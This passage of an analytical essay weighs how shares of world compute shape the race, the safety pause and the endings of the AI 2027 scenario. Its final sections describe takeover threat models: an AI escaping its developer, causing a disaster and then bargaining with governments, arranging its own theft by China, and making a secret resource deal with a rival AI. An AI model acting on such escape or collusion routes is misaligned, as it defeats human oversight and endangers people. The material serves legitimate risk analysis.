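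The president responds by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half the world's compute, five times as much as China. It slowly regains its lead by February, which the AI Futures Project credits to this advantage.

The merger may matter less for the race with China than the story implies. If the projects are level in December and research on both sides keeps accelerating at the rate of spring and summer 2027, OpenBrain would be four to six weeks ahead by February with the merger. Without it, OpenBrain would be two to four weeks ahead, because it would still have twice China's compute. These estimates use elasticities of 0.45 to 1, the range supported by the evidence on research speed.

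The merger also removes OpenBrain's American competitors, which is at least as important. Dean forecasts that Google's AGI work will have 16% of the world's compute in December 2027, more than China's project. If OpenBrain had slowed down alone, Google would have been well placed to overtake it. Under the formula for the lead, a company with 16% would be only one to three weeks behind a company with 20% if their AIs were otherwise equal. In the story, the gap is three to nine months.

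### Whether a merger could reach 50%

A 50% share for OpenBrain is plausible on Dean's figures. Dean projects that the five main American labs will have 65% of the world's compute in December 2027. OpenAI's four rivals account for 45 of those percentage points, and OpenBrain would need 30 of the 45 to reach 50%. It would therefore have to buy two thirds of its rivals' compute, or slightly more if xAI's correct share is 9%. That fits the story, in which five companies sell "most" of their compute, though the fifth would have to be among the other American users, to which Dean gives 11%.

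The AI Futures Project gets the same figure, 50%, by subtracting 20 percentage points from America's 70% share, but it doesn't break down those 20 points.

With the shares measured at the end of 2025, the same merger would have given OpenAI a much smaller share of the world's compute. OpenAI used 8.7% of all chips sold, and its four rivals together used 22%. Buying two thirds of their compute would have brought OpenAI to about 23%. That is 2.7 times what it had, close to the 2.5-fold gain in the story. To reach half the world's compute, the government would also have had to take chips that cloud firms rent to other customers.

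The political assumptions are harder to check. The scenario assumes that the rival companies' leaders don't sue, and that they accept token payments in return for a place in the new management. It also assumes that the government can, within weeks, make the companies' data centres secure enough to use. If even one large company fought the order in court, OpenBrain could lose the months the merger is meant to save.

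Even with the merger, the good ending needs luck. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland said that the people in this ending could not be very confident that things would go well. The writers tried for some time to devise an ending that would still turn out well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't come up with a version in which the international politics seemed realistic.

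### The bargain between the two AIs

China's share matters again in July 2028, when the American AI, Safer-4, is on humanity's side and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not. DeepCent-2 secretly offers a deal that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space, because Safer-4 and the United States are more powerful, and leaves DeepCent-2 the rest. If the resources were divided in proportion to compute, a 5-to-1 advantage would give Safer-4 five sixths of them.

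People on Earth survive mainly because DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth. It lets Safer-4 do almost anything there and even agrees to the overthrow of China's government in exchange for a few more percent of the resources in space. A larger Chinese share of compute would therefore reduce humanity's share of space before it threatened anyone's life. If DeepCent-2 wanted Earth's land or energy, the balance of power would matter far more.

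### Changing the shares

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have tested how the endings change with different shares. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied how long each research step would take and how much AI would speed it up, and assumed training compute stayed constant. Lifland told AXRP that adjusting the scenario's compute numbers "a bit" generally wouldn't change much, but that was an informal judgement.

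Such tests are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that nobody had systematically stress-tested two influential compute-based forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020 and Tom Davidson's from 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether America's compute advantage will keep it ahead, and for how long.

The table below is a new calculation, not one by the AI Futures Project. It assumes that China pools all its compute, that the two sides have equally good AIs, and that bargaining power depends on compute. The lower number in each range uses an elasticity of 0.45 and the higher number uses 1, except where China is ahead. For comparison, *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that research capacity doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six, an elasticity of 0.5. A pause sets work back three months, as in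 the story, so the pressure not to pause is strong whenever the lead is shorter than that.

| Leading lab's share and China's | Compute ratio | Relative research speed | Lead in months | Pressure not to pause | Lead regained after a pause | Final bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.5 | 0.5–0.7 | China leads by 1–2 | Very strong | No | DeepCent-2 gets most |
| 10% and 10%, or 20% and 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Very strong | Only if cyberattacks slow China | Even split |
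| 10% and 5%, or 20% and 10% | 2 | 1.4–2 | 1–2 | Strong | Yes, slowly | Safer-4 gets most |
| 50% and 20% | 2.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 1–2.5 | Strong | Yes, slowly | Safer-4 gets most |
| 20% and 5% | 4 | 1.9–4 | 2–4 | Strong only with the low elasticity | Yes | Safer-4 gets most |
| 50% and 10% | 5 | 2.1–5 | 2–4.5 | Strong only with the low elasticity | Yes | Safer-4 gets most |
| 50% and 5% | 10 | 2.8–10 | 3–6 | Weak | Yes, quickly | The US may not need one |

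Halving both shares would not change these results, because they depend only on the ratio between the shares. OpenAI is on course to have 10% to 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2026, and the chips inside China are on course to make up about 6%. If China pooled those chips, the ratio of OpenAI's share to China's would be close to the 2 to 1 in the story.

Doubling China's share would undermine the plot most. OpenBrain and China would have 20% each, so OpenBrain would have no lead to use for safety work, and the merger would raise its advantage only to 2.5 to 1. Halving China's share to 5% would lengthen OpenBrain's lead to between two and four months. With the high elasticity, OpenBrain could then rebuild its model and still be ahead.

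Whether China pools its chips matters more than either change. Without pooling, OpenBrain would have about nine times as much compute as a single large Chinese company, and the argument that China was about to overtake it would be much weaker.

The theft of Agent-2 limits how far behind these ratios could put DeepCent. China gets the model in February 2027, so even with hardly any compute, DeepCent could be at most about six months behind in August.

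The table also leaves out competition within the United States. Lifland told AXRP that the writers made one company the clear leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, mostly because it had started using far more compute than others early on. He said that if they had foreseen that compute would be less concentrated, they should have expected a close race. He thought that close rivals might trust each other even less than in the story, but that it would be harder for a single company to take all the power.

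A lab with a small lead could also gain a larger share of compute, even if the government never ordered a merger. Its better AI would let it get more value from each chip, so it might buy chips from competitors, as Lifland suggested.

### Losing Taiwan's chip plants

A war over Taiwan would change the supply of compute more than any merger. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027, and hawks in Beijing call for action against the island. By December in the slowdown ending, China is preparing an invasion, but it never carries it out. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, the companion forecast of when AI will automate coding, also assumes no major war or disruption to supply chains.

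*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) takes most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027* but has China invade Taiwan in late 2026. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from taking it. The United States and China both start building replacements, which will take more than four years even on the most optimistic projections. OpenBrain still has the world's largest cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones. The president also limits how many chips it may use. Superhuman AI doesn't arrive before 2030.

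Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this was "a plausible outcome", but complained that the story stopped in 2027. The later years matter most for the shares, because a halt in production leaves everyone with the chips they already have. China's share would then grow only as its own factories added chips to an otherwise fixed world total.

By a rough calculation, that would happen slowly. Suppose the world has 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which about 3.4 million are in China. If no other country made any AI chips for four years and Huawei added 1 million H100e a year, China would have 7.4 million out of 57 million, and its share would rise from 6% to 13%. Its 7.4 million H100e would be slightly more than the 5.5 to 6.7 million that OpenAI is likely to have at the end of 2026, so a pooled Chinese project would overtake OpenAI unless the American labs merged or OpenAI took over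 chips from other users.

The real shift could be larger, because AI chips wear out after about four years and the United States owns most of the chips that would need replacing. Companies would keep old chips running for longer in a shortage, but not indefinitely. On the other hand, some factories outside Taiwan would keep producing.

StanislavKrym, a commenter on the story by Yitz, gave two estimates of chip production after such a war. In the first, the United States makes no chips and China's compute grows by 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations per month each year. That equals about 530,000 H100e a year running at full speed, which is reasonable given that Huawei is adding 880,000 in 2026. The second estimate, from ChatGPT, has the United States adding 100 to 200 H100e a month and China 50 to 150. These numbers are hundreds of times too low, since Huawei alone adds more than 70,000 a month. ChatGPT's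 5% to 15% chance that China would end up with at least twice America's compute deserves little weight for the same reason.

The commenter's conclusion doesn't depend on precise numbers. If both countries were limited to similar amounts of compute, they might reach similarly unsafe AI by 2030, and neither could slow down without falling behind. This case corresponds to a compute ratio of 1 in the table.

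Whether the war would delay superhuman AI depends on when it started. If the world's stock stayed at the 40 million H100e that Dean forecast for the end of 2026, a 20% share would give OpenBrain 8 million H100e instead of the 20 million it has a year later. Its research in December 2027 would then be 34% to 60% slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the step from automated coding to superintelligence to take about a year with no increase in training compute. On their assumptions, a war that began after AI had automated coding could be too late to prevent the takeoff.

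Yitz's long delay is more plausible if AI still needs much more compute to reach that point. AI Futures Project has since moved in this direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. A later date leaves more time for a war to interrupt chip production, and it makes the 2027 shares a weaker guide to who would be ahead.

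### When the AI takes power another way

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI stays inside the leading company because most of the useful chips are there. Lifland argued on AXRP that an escaped AI would struggle to find enough chips without anyone noticing, and that the AIs still inside the companies would improve faster. Under the same two elasticities, an AI that secretly controlled 1% of the world's compute would do research 4 to 20 times more slowly than OpenBrain with 20%. An AI that stays can also gain influence over the company's leaders and then the government.

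In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, as Lifland remembered it, the AI causes a disaster that weakens its opponents, then offers protection to the countries that agree to help it. This strategy could work even for an AI that has already lost the race for compute. It depends on the AI being capable enough to cause the disaster and useful enough afterwards that governments will deal with it, so moving China's share from 10% to 5% would do little to stop it.

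Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe an AI that escapes its developer's control and builds up resources and influence in the wider world. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so a larger American share of compute would offer no protection. They are concerned instead with how much compute any developer is allowed to use.

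China's share could also matter because an escaped AI might go there. Lifland mentioned a scenario by Steven Veld in which an AI arranges for China to steal it. If China let the AI use its whole 10%, the AI would have half of OpenBrain's compute instead of a twentieth. Such an offer would be more useful if China pooled its chips in one project, because the AI would need to win over only one host.

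The number of leading labs also changes the AI's options. If three companies were level, an AI that captured one would have only part of the government's attention, and the other two could use their own AIs to look for it. Lifland wasn't sure this would last, because the government might come to rely on a single supplier.

National shares matter most in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He wants the United States to stay far enough ahead of China that it can give up part of its lead to work on safety. OpenBrain does this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it starts with a lead of only two months.

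Compute alone could hardly provide a much longer lead at the pace of progress in *AI 2027*. If research speed doubles every 1.9 months, a one-year lead requires research about 80 times as fast as China's. Even if research speed rose in proportion to compute (an elasticity of 1), the leading American project would need 80 times as much compute as China. If the project had 50% of the world's compute, China would have to have less than 1%. Slower progress would make a long lead much easier to get, and so would better security, which Aschenbrenner also calls for. In *AI 2027*, China was well behind until it stole Agent-2.
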